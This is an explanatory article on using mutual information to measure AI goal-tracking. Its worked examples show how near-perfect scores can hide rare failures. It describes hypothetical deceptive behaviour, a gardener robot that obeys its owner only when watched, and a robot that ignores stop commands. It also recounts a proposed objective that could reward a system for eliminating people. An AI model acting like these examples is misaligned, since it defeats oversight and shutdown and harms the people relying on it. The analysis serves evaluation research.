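# Mutual information as an alignment measure, and the rare catastrophic failures it can miss

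## Mutual information as a measure of how well a system tracks a goal

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory (the mathematical study of communication), measures in bits how much knowing one uncertain thing reduces uncertainty about another. Engineers use it to work out how much of a message survives a noisy line. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, treat the intended goal as the message and the system's internal state or behaviour as the received signal. On this view, a system tracks its goal well if its state carries most of the information about that goal.

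It is harder to say whether mutual information is evidence of safety, because it is an average and the failures people fear most may be rare.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

A random variable is a quantity with several possible values, each with a probability. Let the random variable G be the intended goal, and the random variable S be the system's state or behaviour. Their joint distribution, p(g,s), gives the probability of each pairing of a goal with a state.

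Suppose an assistant program manages files for a user who wants a file archived half the time and deleted the other half. The assistant always archives the file when the user wants it archived, but when the user wants it deleted, the assistant deletes it only half the time and archives it otherwise.

| | Assistant archives | Assistant deletes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants archiving | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
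| User wants deletion | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The entropy of the goal, H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g), measures the uncertainty about G before anyone looks at the assistant. When the possibilities are equally likely and their number is a power of two, entropy is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the actual one. *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* gives the example of a system with 8 equally likely states, which takes three questions and so has an entropy of 3 bits. The user's wish, which has two equally likely possibilities, has an entropy of 1 bit.

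Conditional entropy, H(G|S), is the average uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing what the assistant did. If the assistant deleted the file, the user must have wanted that, so no uncertainty remains. If it archived the file, the probability that the user wanted archiving is 2/3, which leaves −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits. The assistant archives three times in four, so H(G|S) ≈ 3/4 × 0.918 + 1/4 × 0 ≈ 0.689 bits.

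Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(G;S) = H(G) − H(G|S) ≈ 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits.

Dividing by H(G) gives a tracking score of 31% out of a possible 100%. The missing 0.689 bits are the deficit. The tracking score is not a success rate, since this assistant does what its user wants 75% of the time.

There is a second way to reach the same number. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is the average of log₂(p/q), with the average taken under P. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Mutual information is a special case, as *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) sets out: P is the real joint distribution, and Q is the one that would hold if goal and state had the same totals but nothing to do with each other. For the file assistant the three non-zero cells contribute

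½ log₂(½ ÷ ⅜) + ¼ log₂(¼ ÷ ⅜) + ¼ log₂(¼ ÷ ⅛) ≈ 0.2075 − 0.1462 + 0.2500 ≈ 0.311 bits.

The middle term is negative. It comes from the one case in which the assistant goes against its user, and the terms for the two successes outweigh it in the total.

### Confusion and deception

*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) gives the clearest version of the proposal. Young starts with two ways a system can fail its users that often look the same from outside. In goal drift, or confusion, the system sincerely pursues a goal that differs from the intended one. In deceptive alignment, the system has its own goal and acts to hide it.

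A single pair of variables cannot hold both failures apart. Young's distinction turns on three: the intended goal G, the goal the system actually has (written G′ here) and its observable behaviour S. It helps to add a fourth, O, for whether anyone is observing, because a deceiver may behave well only while someone is looking. With these four variables, one way to write down ideal alignment is as three conditions:

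- H(G|G′) = 0. The system's actual goal leaves no doubt about the intended one.
- H(G′|S) = 0. Its behaviour leaves no doubt about its actual goal.
- I(S;O|G′) = 0. For a given actual goal, its behaviour carries no information about whether anyone is watching.

The conditions on H(G|G′) and H(G′|S) express Young's distinction between drift and deception in symbols. Drift is entropy between the intended goal and the actual one, and deception is entropy between the actual goal and the behaviour people can observe. The condition on O adds to that account.

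Two robot gardeners with different owners illustrate the difference. Every week, each owner wants one bed planted with either flowers or vegetables, equally often. Each owner watches the robot in half the weeks, chosen at random. The first robot misunderstands its owner one week in four, and always plants what it thinks the owner wants, whether or not the owner is watching. The second robot understands its owner perfectly, but its goal is to grow whatever will sell best that week, which is also flowers or vegetables equally often and is independent of what the owner wants. It plants what the owner wants when the owner is watching, and what will sell best otherwise.

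| Quantity, in bits | Confused gardener | Deceptive gardener |
|---|---|---|
| I(G;S), all weeks | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| I(G;S), watched weeks only | 0.19 | 1 |
| I(G;S), unwatched weeks only | 0.19 | 0 |
| H(G′\|S), all weeks | 0 | 0.81 |
| I(S;O\|G′) | 0 | 0.31 |

Over all weeks, both robots plant the right thing three times in four and score 19%, so the top row can't distinguish them, but the rest of the table does. The confused gardener's behaviour shows exactly what it was trying to do, but it was mistaken about what its instructions were. The deceptive gardener's goal also breaches the first condition, since a deceiver needs something to hide, but the last two rows identify it as a deceiver.

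Young's practical reason for drawing the distinction is that the remedies also differ. Clearer instructions would help the first owner but not the second, whose robot already has accurate information about what the owner wants. The second owner needs unannounced visits or some way to look inside the robot, and G′ is hidden and hard to measure. An owner who judged only by the weeks spent at the fence would give the deceptive gardener a perfect score.

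In another paper from the same year, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young proposed the Safety-Capability Ratio as a measure of alignment quality. It has the same form as the tracking score, but its two variables are the true content of a concept such as "harm" and the AI system's specification of that concept.

### An earlier proposal to maximise information

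Around 2023 an anonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong had gone further and suggested that a system should maximise a mutual information. In a post listed on LessWrong's *Information Theory* page, the contributor considered successive states of the world, W₁ and W₂, and assumed that people's values pick out an ideal next state, which accidents, biases and bad decisions distort into the actual one. The contributor proposed choosing the policy π, the system's rule for selecting actions, that maximises I(W₁;W₂|π). If the current state influences the actual next state only through the ideal one, this quantity cannot exceed the mutual information between the ideal and actual next states. Raising it therefore raises a lower bound on that mutual information, without anyone having to find out what people's values are.

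A commenter answered that mutual information is very different from the conventional notion of error. Any fixed rule that sends each current state to a different next state maximises mutual information for those states, however terrible the next states are. Living people are also harder to predict than most physical processes, so a system with this objective would have a reason to get rid of them. The commenter suggested instead using a KL divergence to penalise the system for straying from a policy already known to be safe.

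The original contributor replied that nobody can say what a safe policy is in every possible situation, and that the objective splits into H(W₂) − H(W₂|W₁), so it rewards variety in the states reached as well as predictability. The second reply is correct, and it rules out a world frozen in a single state, which would score zero, but not a lifeless world that runs through a vast number of states on a fixed schedule. The weak step is the earlier inference from information to resemblance, because an actual next state can encode the ideal one perfectly without resembling it at all.

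### What makes the measure attractive

Ordinary measures of error require a distance between goals, such as how far archiving is from deleting, and people have no agreed units for that distance. Mutual information requires only a record of which goals go with which states. Renaming the goals, or replacing them with code numbers, leaves it unchanged as long as no two goals get the same name. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove this by changing the names and then changing them back. Neither step can add information, and the second restores the original names, so the first cannot have lost any.

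The same property is a serious weakness. An assistant that deleted every file its user wanted archived, and archived every file its user wanted deleted, would score 100%. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this for a robot that assists a person. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. In the paper's smallest example, there are two goals, and a working interface delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface is rewired so that each goal produces the other's outcome, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. The paper concludes that no function of this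 information can guarantee that people attain their goals, although a high enough rate of attainment guarantees a certain amount of information.

A second attraction of mutual information is the data-processing inequality. If three variables form a chain, so that the first affects the third only through the second, then the third cannot carry more information about the first than the second does. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states equivalently that no manipulation of a variable, deterministic or random, can increase its information about another.

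For alignment, this means that anyone who knows how much goal information entered a system can put an upper limit on how much comes out, without inspecting the system. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the inequality to human feedback. People's values shape their judgements, and their judgements shape the ratings that developers use to train a model. The ratings can therefore carry no more information about the values than the stage with less capacity can transmit. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a user's intention, the prompt and the model's output, but only as an analogy, and it computes no information quantities from its data. The number of distinguishable behaviours also limits how much an observer can learn. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two distinguishable behaviours,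 observing the behaviour can reveal at most one bit about the goal, however skilled the execution.

The inequality allows the two amounts of information to be equal. Young cites it to support the claim that a specification of an ambiguous external concept must always hold less information than the concept itself, but ruling out equality requires the further assumption that the concept lies outside what any specification can fix. The inequality also applies only when the variables form a chain. The deceptive gardener's actual goal holds no information about its owner's wishes, yet its behaviour holds 0.19 bits, because its knowledge of those wishes affects its behaviour without passing through its goal.

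Information also adds up over parts. If a goal has components G₁ and G₂, the chain rule gives

I(G₁,G₂;S) = I(G₁;S) + I(G₂;S|G₁),

and the pattern continues for any number of components. An evaluator can therefore break a large goal into pieces and account for every bit. The second term is conditional on the first component, though, and simply summing the separate scores can mislead. *Communication complexity of approximate maximum matching in the message-passing model* (2017) states when the plain sum errs in which direction: it can fall short of the total if the components are independent, and can exceed it if they are independent once S is known. An extreme case of falling short is a system that records only whether two independent yes-or-no wishes have the same answer. It has no information about either wish alone and one full bit about the pair.

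Deficits can be broken down in a similar way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random one-step situations in which a person with one of five goals picks the best of eight actions. Identifying one of five equally likely goals takes 2.32 bits of information. On average, the outcome provided 0.50 bits. Of the rest, 0.14 bits were lost because different goals called for the same action, and 1.69 because different actions could lead to the same outcome. A designer with these figures would know to work on the unreliable link between actions and outcomes before the choice of actions.

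### An average over a distribution that someone chooses

All of these quantities are expectations, so they weight each goal and state by its probability. Those probabilities depend on the system and also on what people ask of it, how often, and in what circumstances. Someone has to specify them before calculating any of the quantities.

The tracking score depends heavily on the mix of goals and situations used to calculate it. If the file assistant behaves as before but the user wants deletion one time in ten instead of one time in two, the entropy of the goal drops from 1 bit to 0.469, the mutual information drops from 0.311 bits to 0.186, and the tracking score rises from 31% to 40%. If the user never wants deletion, H(G) is zero and the score is undefined. The deceptive gardener scores 100%, 0% or 19%, depending on whether the calculation uses watched weeks, unwatched weeks or an even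 mixture.

Researchers who use these measures acknowledge that the results depend on the assumed distribution of goals or values. Cao evaluates the capacity of human feedback for a given distribution of values and notes that the capacity changes with that distribution. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the distribution over goals as belonging to whoever is trying to infer the goal. They make it uniform unless they say otherwise, and it can represent either a designer's ignorance or how often each goal occurs in a real population of users. Changing the list of candidate goals changes the result, and goals missing from the list are not counted.

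In practice, whoever assembles the test cases often chooses the distribution, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice. A situation they expect once in a million uses has a weight of one in a million in the average, however much harm a mistake there would cause.

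## How much rare failure a near-perfect score permits

Young's first condition for ideal alignment requires only that the mutual information between the intended goal and the system's actual goal be approximately equal to H(G), and Young doesn't specify how close it must be. Whether a shortfall of 0.1% is negligible depends on how many failures it allows, which we can count using three imaginary systems.

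Each is a warehouse robot that can fetch any of M = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 items, and customers want every item equally often. G is the item the customer wants, and S is the item the robot fetches. Identifying one of 2²⁰ equally likely items takes 20 bits, so H(G) = 20. The tracking score divides I(G;S) by H(G) alone. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, recommend this over the more common practice of dividing by the average of the two variables' entropies. With the average, the denominator depends on the output of the system being tested, and they found that this can change which algorithm looks best.

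### System A: occasional random mistakes

A context, X, is the situation in which the system acts. System A fetches the right item in all but a fraction ε of contexts, and in the rest it fetches a wrong item at random. Someone who sees only the fetched item still doesn't know whether it is the right one or, if it isn't, which item is.

The first is whether this was one of the failures. On average that takes h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1−ε) log₂(1−ε) bits. This is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability ε. If it was a failure, the observer must also find out which of the other M−1 items the customer wanted. That takes log₂(M−1) bits, which is almost exactly 20, but only in a fraction ε of cases. The deficit is therefore

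H(G|S) = h(ε) + ε log₂(M−1).

If A fails once in a thousand contexts, the deficit is about 0.0114 + 0.0200 = 0.0314 bits, and the score is (20 − 0.0314)/20 = 99.84%. If it fails once in a million, the deficit is about 0.0000214 + 0.0000200 = 0.0000414 bits, and the score is 99.99979%. The first term would be zero for an observer who could also see X and recognise the bad contexts, so about a third of the first deficit and about half of the second come from not knowing which contexts are bad.

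Solving the formula for ε gives the failure rate for a given score. A score of 99.9% leaves a deficit of 0.02 bits, which A reaches at ε ≈ 0.00062, or about one failure in 1,600. A robot with that failure rate that filled 10,000 orders a day would send out about six wrong items daily.

The failure rate that a given score permits also depends on the number of items on the list. If the warehouse held only two items, H(G) would be 1 bit, and a robot with A's kind of fault would score 99.9% if it failed about once in 15,000 orders. Two systems with the same score can therefore have failure rates that differ almost tenfold only because one has more goals to choose from.

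### System B: a stop command that never works

System B correctly fetches every item it is asked for. But one instruction in a million is a command to stop, and B always responds by fetching a random item instead of stopping.

B's random choices have the same distribution over the items as genuine orders, so whichever item B fetches, the probability that the real instruction was to stop is still one in a million. The observer is unsure only whether the instruction was to stop, so the deficit is h(10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.0000214 bits. The stop command raises H(G) very slightly, to 20.0000014 bits, and B scores 99.99989%.

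That is higher than A's score at the same overall failure rate, because B's mistakes are more systematic and systematic mistakes lower mutual information less. An observer who learns that A has failed still has a million candidates for what the customer wanted, but only one if B has failed. Teaching B to obey every stop command would raise its score to 100%, a gain of about 0.0001 percentage points. If the evaluator left the stop command off the list of goals, B would already score 100%.

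Mutual information is still more sensitive to rare categories than plain accuracy is. Hu, He and Yuan (2011), in *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications*, discuss an example by David MacKay in which two classifiers each sort 100 cases, 90 from a common class and 10 from a rare one. Both give 6 wrong answers and decline to answer 11 times, so their error rates are identical. But one recognises 9 of the 10 rare cases and the other only 5. Mutual information is higher for the first, at 0.275 bits against 0.250, and the first is surely the better classifier.

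However, this extra weight grows only logarithmically as commands become rarer. If stop commands made up a tenth of all instructions, B would lose about 4.7 bits for each one it ignored. At one in a million, it would lose about 21.4 bits for each. The commands are then 100,000 times rarer, but the loss for each ignored command is less than five times as large, so the total penalty almost vanishes.

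### System C: two goals swapped

System C has no random faults. It fetches item 2 for every customer who wants item 1, item 1 for every customer who wants item 2, and the right item for everyone else. It fails on 2 of the 1,048,576 items, or one order in 524,288.

A robot that always swaps two items has a deficit of zero and scores 100%, as did the file assistant that archived whatever its user wanted deleted. This is because an observer who knows about the swap can tell from the fetched item exactly what the customer wanted. A robot that always fetched the next item in the catalogue after the one ordered would also score 100%, even though it would get every order wrong.

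Hu and colleagues studied several measures that rescale mutual information to run from 0 to 1. They proved that if a classifier that always gives an answer scores 1, then either all its answers are right or exchanging labels would make them all right. A score of 1 is therefore necessary for exact classification but not sufficient.

They also proved that the score does not always rise with the number of right answers. Suppose a robot handles two equally popular items and always fetches the wrong one, which scores 100%. If engineers improve it until it is right half the time, at random, its score falls to 0%. When it is always right, it scores 100% again. Engineers relying on the score would therefore think that the first half of the repair was making the robot worse.

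| System | Deficit, in bits | Tracking score | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ε = 10⁻³ | 0.0314 | 99.84% | 1 in 1,000 |
| A, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000414 | 99.99979% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| B | 0.0000214 | 99.99989% | 1 in 1,000,000, including every stop command |
| C | 0 | 100% | 1 in 524,288, including every order for two items |

### The fewest and the most failures a score allows

A's formula is also a general law. Robert Fano derived it in the early 1950s for noisy communication channels. If someone guesses G from S by any method, and the guess is wrong with probability Pₑ, then

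H(G|S) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(M−1).

The short proof in *Quantum information theory* uses the two questions from the discussion of A. Learning whether the guess was wrong takes at most h(Pₑ) bits. Only a wrong guess leaves more to learn, and telling the remaining M−1 possibilities apart then takes at most log₂(M−1) bits.

Fano's inequality sets a minimum failure rate, because a large deficit requires a large Pₑ. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, give the condition for equality. In every state, the best guess must have the same chance of being wrong, and the remaining probability must be spread evenly over all the other goals. System A meets this condition, so each of its mistakes adds as much as possible to the deficit, and it reaches that deficit with the fewest failures. One failure in 1,600 is therefore the lowest rate possible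 for any robot with a score of 99.9% on this catalogue. Fetching an item counts as a guess, so the minimum applies to what the robot does as well as to what an observer infers.

A different result supplies a ceiling. Let Pₑ* be the error rate of the best possible guess, by an observer who knows the whole joint distribution and always picks the likeliest goal. Then

Pₑ* ≤ ½ H(G|S),

with the deficit in bits. Several researchers proved this independently, and it usually goes by the names of two of them, Hellman and Raviv.

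A robot that confuses similar items can reach the ceiling. Suppose it treats two items as the same product and always fetches the first. Each time it does, there is exactly one bit of uncertainty about which item the customer wanted, and half of the orders for the pair go wrong. Each failure therefore accounts for only 2 bits of deficit, compared with about 31 for A at one failure in a thousand. If such pairs make up 2% of the catalogue, the deficit is 0.02 bits and the score is 99.9%, the same as A's, but the robot fails once in 100 orders, sixteen times as often as A does at that score.

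| Tracking score, 20-bit goal | Deficit, in bits | Fewest failures (Fano) | Most failures by the best guess (Hellman–Raviv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 | 1 in 143 | 1 in 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | 0.002 | 1 in 17,800 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.0002 | 1 in 195,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability*, mapped the whole region between the floor and the tightest possible ceiling. That ceiling coincides with the Hellman–Raviv bound whenever the best guess is right at least half the time. They showed that every point on both edges of the region corresponds to some distribution. Better mathematics therefore can't close the gap in the table, because two systems with the same deficit can have different error rates.

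Both bounds are much less useful when scores are low. For a robot that fetches items at random, the deficit is 20 bits and the Hellman–Raviv bound gives an upper limit of 10 on the error probability, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* offers the alternative limit 1 − 2^(−H(G|S)), which is always below 1 but is up to 1.4 times as high when the deficit is small. Fano's lower bound can also be far below the true error probability. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduces an analysis by G. Smith of a program that reveals 5 bits of a 32-bit secret. Fano's inequality implies that someone guessing the secret will be wrong at least 81% of the time. The true figure is more than 99.999999%, because the other 27 bits remain unknown.

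Alignment researchers have mostly used the floor. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, studied groups of AI agents that have to work out their roles from limited evidence. Their theorem bounds the probability that an agent picks the wrong one of M actions, given the mutual information I between the evidence and the right action:

Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M, in bits.

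This is Fano's inequality with h(Pₑ) replaced by its largest possible value, 1 bit, and it requires that all M actions be equally likely to be right. It supports their conclusion that no alignment method can succeed if the evidence carries too little information. But for 20-bit goals, the right-hand side is zero or negative at every score of 95% or more, so this version of the inequality can show that a poor system must make errors but gives no information about a nearly perfect one.

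Cao combines a Fano-type lower bound with an upper bound from the PAC–Bayes theorems of learning theory. Those theorems limit a trained model's true error using its measured error on data and how far training has moved it from a starting assumption. Unlike mutual information, measured error depends on which answer counts as right.

### What score would certify one failure in a million

Suppose a regulator wants a score that guarantees a failure rate of at most one in a million on the 20-bit catalogue. By Fano's inequality, any system that scores below 99.99979% must fail more often than that. But a score of 99.99979% does not guarantee the rate, because a system whose mistakes are less confusing than A's can have the same deficit and fail more often. The Hellman–Raviv bound guarantees the rate for every pattern of mistakes if the deficit is at most 0.000002 bits, which corresponds to a score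 of 99.99999%.

The stricter threshold can't be relaxed by much. A robot that confuses one pair of items, and always fetches the first of the two, has a deficit of 2/M ≈ 0.0000019 bits. It fails slightly less than once in a million orders, so it only just passes. B's score lies between the two thresholds. From B's deficit alone, a regulator could conclude only that the best guess at its instructions is wrong between once in two million times and once in 94,000.

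Even a guaranteed failure rate of one in a million allows a system to ignore every stop command if stop commands are also one in a million. All of B's failures fit within this allowance. To guarantee that an observer could recognise at least half of the stop commands from the system's behaviour, the regulator would have to limit the deficit to 0.000001 bits, which means a score of 99.999995%. A stricter guarantee or a rarer command would require a score even closer to 100%.

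No threshold excludes C, because it already has the highest possible score, as does the robot that gets every order wrong. The Hellman–Raviv bound holds for both. It limits the errors of an observer who knows how the robot's choices relate to its orders and infers the orders from the choices, and in both cases that observer makes no errors. The bound does not limit how often the robot brings customers the wrong thing.

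### Fixing the interpretation in advance

One objection is that nobody would evaluate a warehouse robot this way. Every item has a name, so an evaluator can decide before the test that fetching item 1 means the robot took item 1 to be the goal. The evaluator would then catch C's error the first time a customer ordered either of the swapped items.

Fixing an interpretation does expose C, but it leaves I(G;S) at 20 bits and C's score at 100%. The evaluator finds the failures by translating each state into a goal, comparing it with the intended one and counting the mismatches, which gives an error rate. The repair therefore adds a second measure to mutual information, and in C's case only the second measure detects the problem.

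In *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection*, Newman, Cantwell and Young (2019) see it as an advantage that mutual information does not depend on which labels are used when comparing ways of dividing people into communities. But they point out that even when two labellings agree perfectly, nobody can work out one from the other without knowing which label corresponds to which. Ordinary mutual information does not count the information needed to specify that correspondence.

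There are M! ways to match M items one-to-one with M states, so specifying a dictionary for a million items takes about 18.5 million bits. C's dictionary differs from the intended one by a single swap, and identifying the two swapped items takes about 39 bits. Those 39 bits are the whole difference between C and a perfect robot, and the tracking score doesn't measure them. Newman and colleagues propose a corrected measure that subtracts the information needed to specify the table matching the two sets of labels, but it would not detect the swap either. The amount subtracted depends only on how often each label occurs, so it would be the same for C and a perfect robot tested on the same orders.

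The reply therefore holds only if somebody has the right dictionary and has checked the entries that matter. An auditor who tests 1,000 different items chosen at random has about a 0.2% chance of including one of the two that C swaps. For an even chance, the auditor would have to test around 307,000. If the swapped entries are an ordinary order and a stop command, the auditor must think to test the stop command. The dictionary must also stay the same after the test. If a system's states mean one thing under evaluation and another in use, an auditor who relies on a fixed interpretation will be confident but wrong about what the states mean in use.

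All of this is harder when S is an internal state, such as the pattern of activity in a neural network, because internal states don't come with names. The counterpart of relabelling is a reversible transformation, which *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) discusses. A network could use one to scramble its representation of the goal thoroughly without losing any information. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that the form of a representation matters in practice. Every reversible encoding of an input has the maximum mutual information with it, but some are much easier to use than others. The researchers deliberately trained a reversible encoding on which even the best linear classifier, a simple program that adds up weighted features, performed badly. Similarly, the part of an AI system that chooses its actions could have all the information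 about the goal in a form that it can't use.

The reply is most convincing when S is visible behaviour and the goals are simple. For example, relabelling can't turn deleting a file into archiving it. With a request such as "tidy up my documents", someone has to be able to judge whether the result is what the user wanted, even in rare and unfamiliar cases. Mutual information seemed attractive partly because it didn't require such judgements. But an evaluator needs a reliable source of them to tell C from a robot that works, and with that source could count the failures directly.

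## Pointwise mutual information and single cases

An evaluator who distrusts an average can look at the individual values behind it. Mutual information is the average of a quantity called pointwise mutual information, which has a value for each pairing of a goal g with a state s:

i(g;s) = log₂ [p(g,s) / (p(g) p(s))].

The numerator is how often the goal and the state occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. Weighting each pointwise value by p(g,s) and summing gives Σ p(g,s) log₂ [p(g,s)/(p(g)p(s))], which is the KL form of I(G;S).

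Since p(g,s)/p(s) is p(g|s), the probability of the goal given the state, pointwise mutual information also equals log₂ [p(g|s)/p(g)]. A positive value means that observing the state raises the probability of the person's actual goal, a negative value means that it lowers that probability, and zero means that it leaves it unchanged.

The file assistant, which always archives on request but deletes only half the time, shows both signs.

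| User wants | Assistant does | How often | Probability of the user's actual wish, before and after seeing the action | Pointwise value, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archiving | Archives | 1/2 | 1/2, then 2/3 | +0.415 |
| Deletion | Archives | 1/4 | 1/2, then 1/3 | −0.585 |
| Deletion | Deletes | 1/4 | 1/2, then 1 | +1 |

The weighted average is 0.311 bits, as before. The assistant never deletes a file that the user wants archived, so the value for that pairing, minus infinity, has no weight in the average.

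The pointwise mutual information between a state and a goal g is at most −log₂ p(g), which it reaches when g is certain given the state. It has no lower bound.

### Word associations and short messages

Robert Fano defined pointwise mutual information in his 1961 textbook *Transmission of Information* and called it "mutual information", a name now used for its average. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, used it to help people write dictionaries. They counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words and compared the count with what chance would predict. In 15 million words of Associated Press news from 1987, "doctors" and "nurses" scored 10.7 bits, meaning they appeared together about 1,700 times as often as expected by chance. "Doctor" and "with" scored 0.96 bits. Pairs scoring above about 3 bits tended to be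 interesting.

A lexicographer needs to know which pairs of words occur together unusually often, so the average over all pairs would have been little use. For example, "save" and "from" scored 4.4 bits, meaning they occurred together about 21 times as often as expected by chance, but many dictionaries, including *Webster's Ninth New Collegiate*, had no mention of "from" in their entries for "save".

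In coding theory, the usual name for the same quantity is information density. A code sends a block of n symbols, and if the channel treats each symbol independently and the symbols are chosen independently, the density of the block is the sum of the densities of its symbols. Over a very long block, the total stays close to n times the average, so the average tells an engineer nearly everything. Over a short block, an unlucky run of noise can leave the total well below that. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, worked out what this costs. The highest rate at which a code can work, in bits per symbol, is close to

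C − √(V/n) Q⁻¹(ε),

where ε is the error probability that the engineer will accept and C is the channel's capacity, the highest average information per symbol. V is the variance of the information density, and Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations by which a bell curve falls short with probability ε.

Suppose a channel flips 11% of the binary digits it transmits. The pointwise mutual information is +0.83 bits for each digit that arrives intact and −2.18 bits for each flipped digit, for an average of 0.5 bits per digit. The total for a block of 1,000 digits therefore averages 500 bits, with a standard deviation of about 30. To accept only one failed block in a thousand, an engineer must allow for a total about 3.1 standard deviations below the average, so the block can carry only about 408 bits.

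Strassen had already shown the role of the variance for channels with finitely many symbols and no memory. Polyanskiy and colleagues added bounds that are tight for blocks as short as 100 symbols and extended the formula to channels with Gaussian noise. Communication engineers therefore have a well-developed theory of how far single messages differ from the average.

### Values for the three robots

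The warehouse robots have about a million equally likely items to fetch, so a correct delivery scores about +20 bits, while a failure scores very differently.

| System | Correct delivery, in bits | Failure, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A, failing once in 1,000 orders | +20.0 | −10.0 |
| A, failing once in 1,000,000 orders | +20.0 | −19.9 |
| B, ignoring a rare stop command | +20.0 | 0 |
| C, swapping two items | +20.0 | +20.0 |

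When A fails, it fetches a wrong item at random. Suppose the version that fails once in a million orders brings a kettle to a customer who wanted a lamp. Before the delivery, an observer would have put the probability that the customer wanted a lamp at one in a million. After seeing the kettle, the observer puts it at about one in a trillion, because A would almost certainly have fetched a lamp if the customer had wanted one. The probability has fallen by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits.

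These values also account for A's deficit of 0.0000414 bits. About 0.0000200 bits are missing because the failures don't contribute the +20 they would have as correct deliveries. Another 0.0000199 come from the failures' negative values. The remaining 0.0000014 come from the correct deliveries, which each score slightly below 20 when the observer can't rule out a failure.

B's random choice of item is no evidence for or against a stop command, so the value is exactly zero. If B had stopped, the value would have been +19.9. C's swapped deliveries score the full +20, because they still identify the order with certainty.

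Coding theorists would also report the variance, which for A is much more informative than the average. The standard deviation of A's values is 0.04 bits, almost a thousand times its deficit. But a bell curve with that standard deviation would badly underestimate the risk. Each failure lies about 1,000 standard deviations below the average, which would be virtually impossible under that curve, yet A fails once in a million orders. The coding theorists' formula works because a long block adds up many small fluctuations, which a single order does not. C's variance is zero, and so is the variance of a robot that always fetches the next item in the catalogue.

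### Why misleading cases barely move the average

Two short proofs show that A's pattern holds in general. Strongly negative pointwise values must be rare, so they have very little effect on mutual information.

Take all the pairings with a value of −t or below. For each of them, the definition gives p(g,s) ≤ 2^(−t) p(g) p(s). Adding these inequalities puts the probability of meeting such a pairing on the left. On the right is 2^(−t) multiplied by the probability that an independently drawn goal and state would form one, which is at most 1. Therefore

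P[i(G;S) ≤ −t] ≤ 2^(−t).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding* gives the same inequality for any two probability distributions. The inequality limits a value of −19.9 bits to at most about one in a million cases. A fails about that often, so it is almost at the limit.

Pairings with negative pointwise mutual information lower the average by at most about 0.53 bits in total. Let w be the ratio p(g,s)/(p(g)p(s)), so that each pairing contributes p(g)p(s) × w log₂ w to the mutual information. As w falls from 1 towards 0, w log₂ w drops from zero to a minimum of −(log₂ e)/e ≈ −0.531, at w = 1/e, and then climbs back towards zero. The weights p(g)p(s) of the negative terms add up to at most 1, so the terms add up to no less than about −0.531. *A General Formula for Compound Channel Capacity* (2016) uses this argument as a step in a proof about channels whose exact behaviour is uncertain.

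A robot like A would reach that maximum if it failed on about 37% of its orders, with each failure scoring only −1.44 bits. The largest possible loss therefore comes from common, mildly misleading cases. For t above 1.44, values of −t or below can subtract at most t × 2^(−t) bits in total, and this limit shrinks quickly as t grows.

| Pointwise value | Highest possible frequency | Most that such cases can subtract, in bits | Share of a 20-bit goal |
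|---|---|---|---|
| −5 or below | 1 in 32 | 0.16 | 0.8% |
| −10 or below | 1 in 1,024 | 0.0098 | 0.05% |
| −20 or below | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.000019 | 0.0001% |
| −30 or below | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.000000028 | 0.00000014% |

When a case is one bit more misleading, its penalty is one bit larger but its maximum possible frequency is halved, so the most misleading cases are the hardest to detect from an average.

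The lopsided shape also appears in privacy research, where the aim is for published data to reveal little about a secret. Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Information Density Bounds for Privacy*, describe earlier work that found a long tail of negative values and a much shorter range of positive ones. They show that a strongly negative value nearly rules out one possible secret, which helps an adversary who wants to minimise losses from wrong guesses. Limiting the largest positive value for each outcome, known as pointwise maximal leakage, guards against an adversary who instead wants to maximise a gain. With an AI system, a strongly negative value nearly rules out what the user actually wanted.

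The limit of 2^(−t) holds only if the cases come from the distribution used to calculate the values. Suppose the owner of the deceptive gardener calculates them from watched weeks, in which the robot always plants what the owner wants. Every mismatch then has a value of minus infinity and a probability of zero. In unwatched weeks, the robot plants the wrong thing half the time. If the owner later looked at a recording of those weeks, they could use the values to detect every mismatch, but the limit would not have guaranteed that mismatches were rare.

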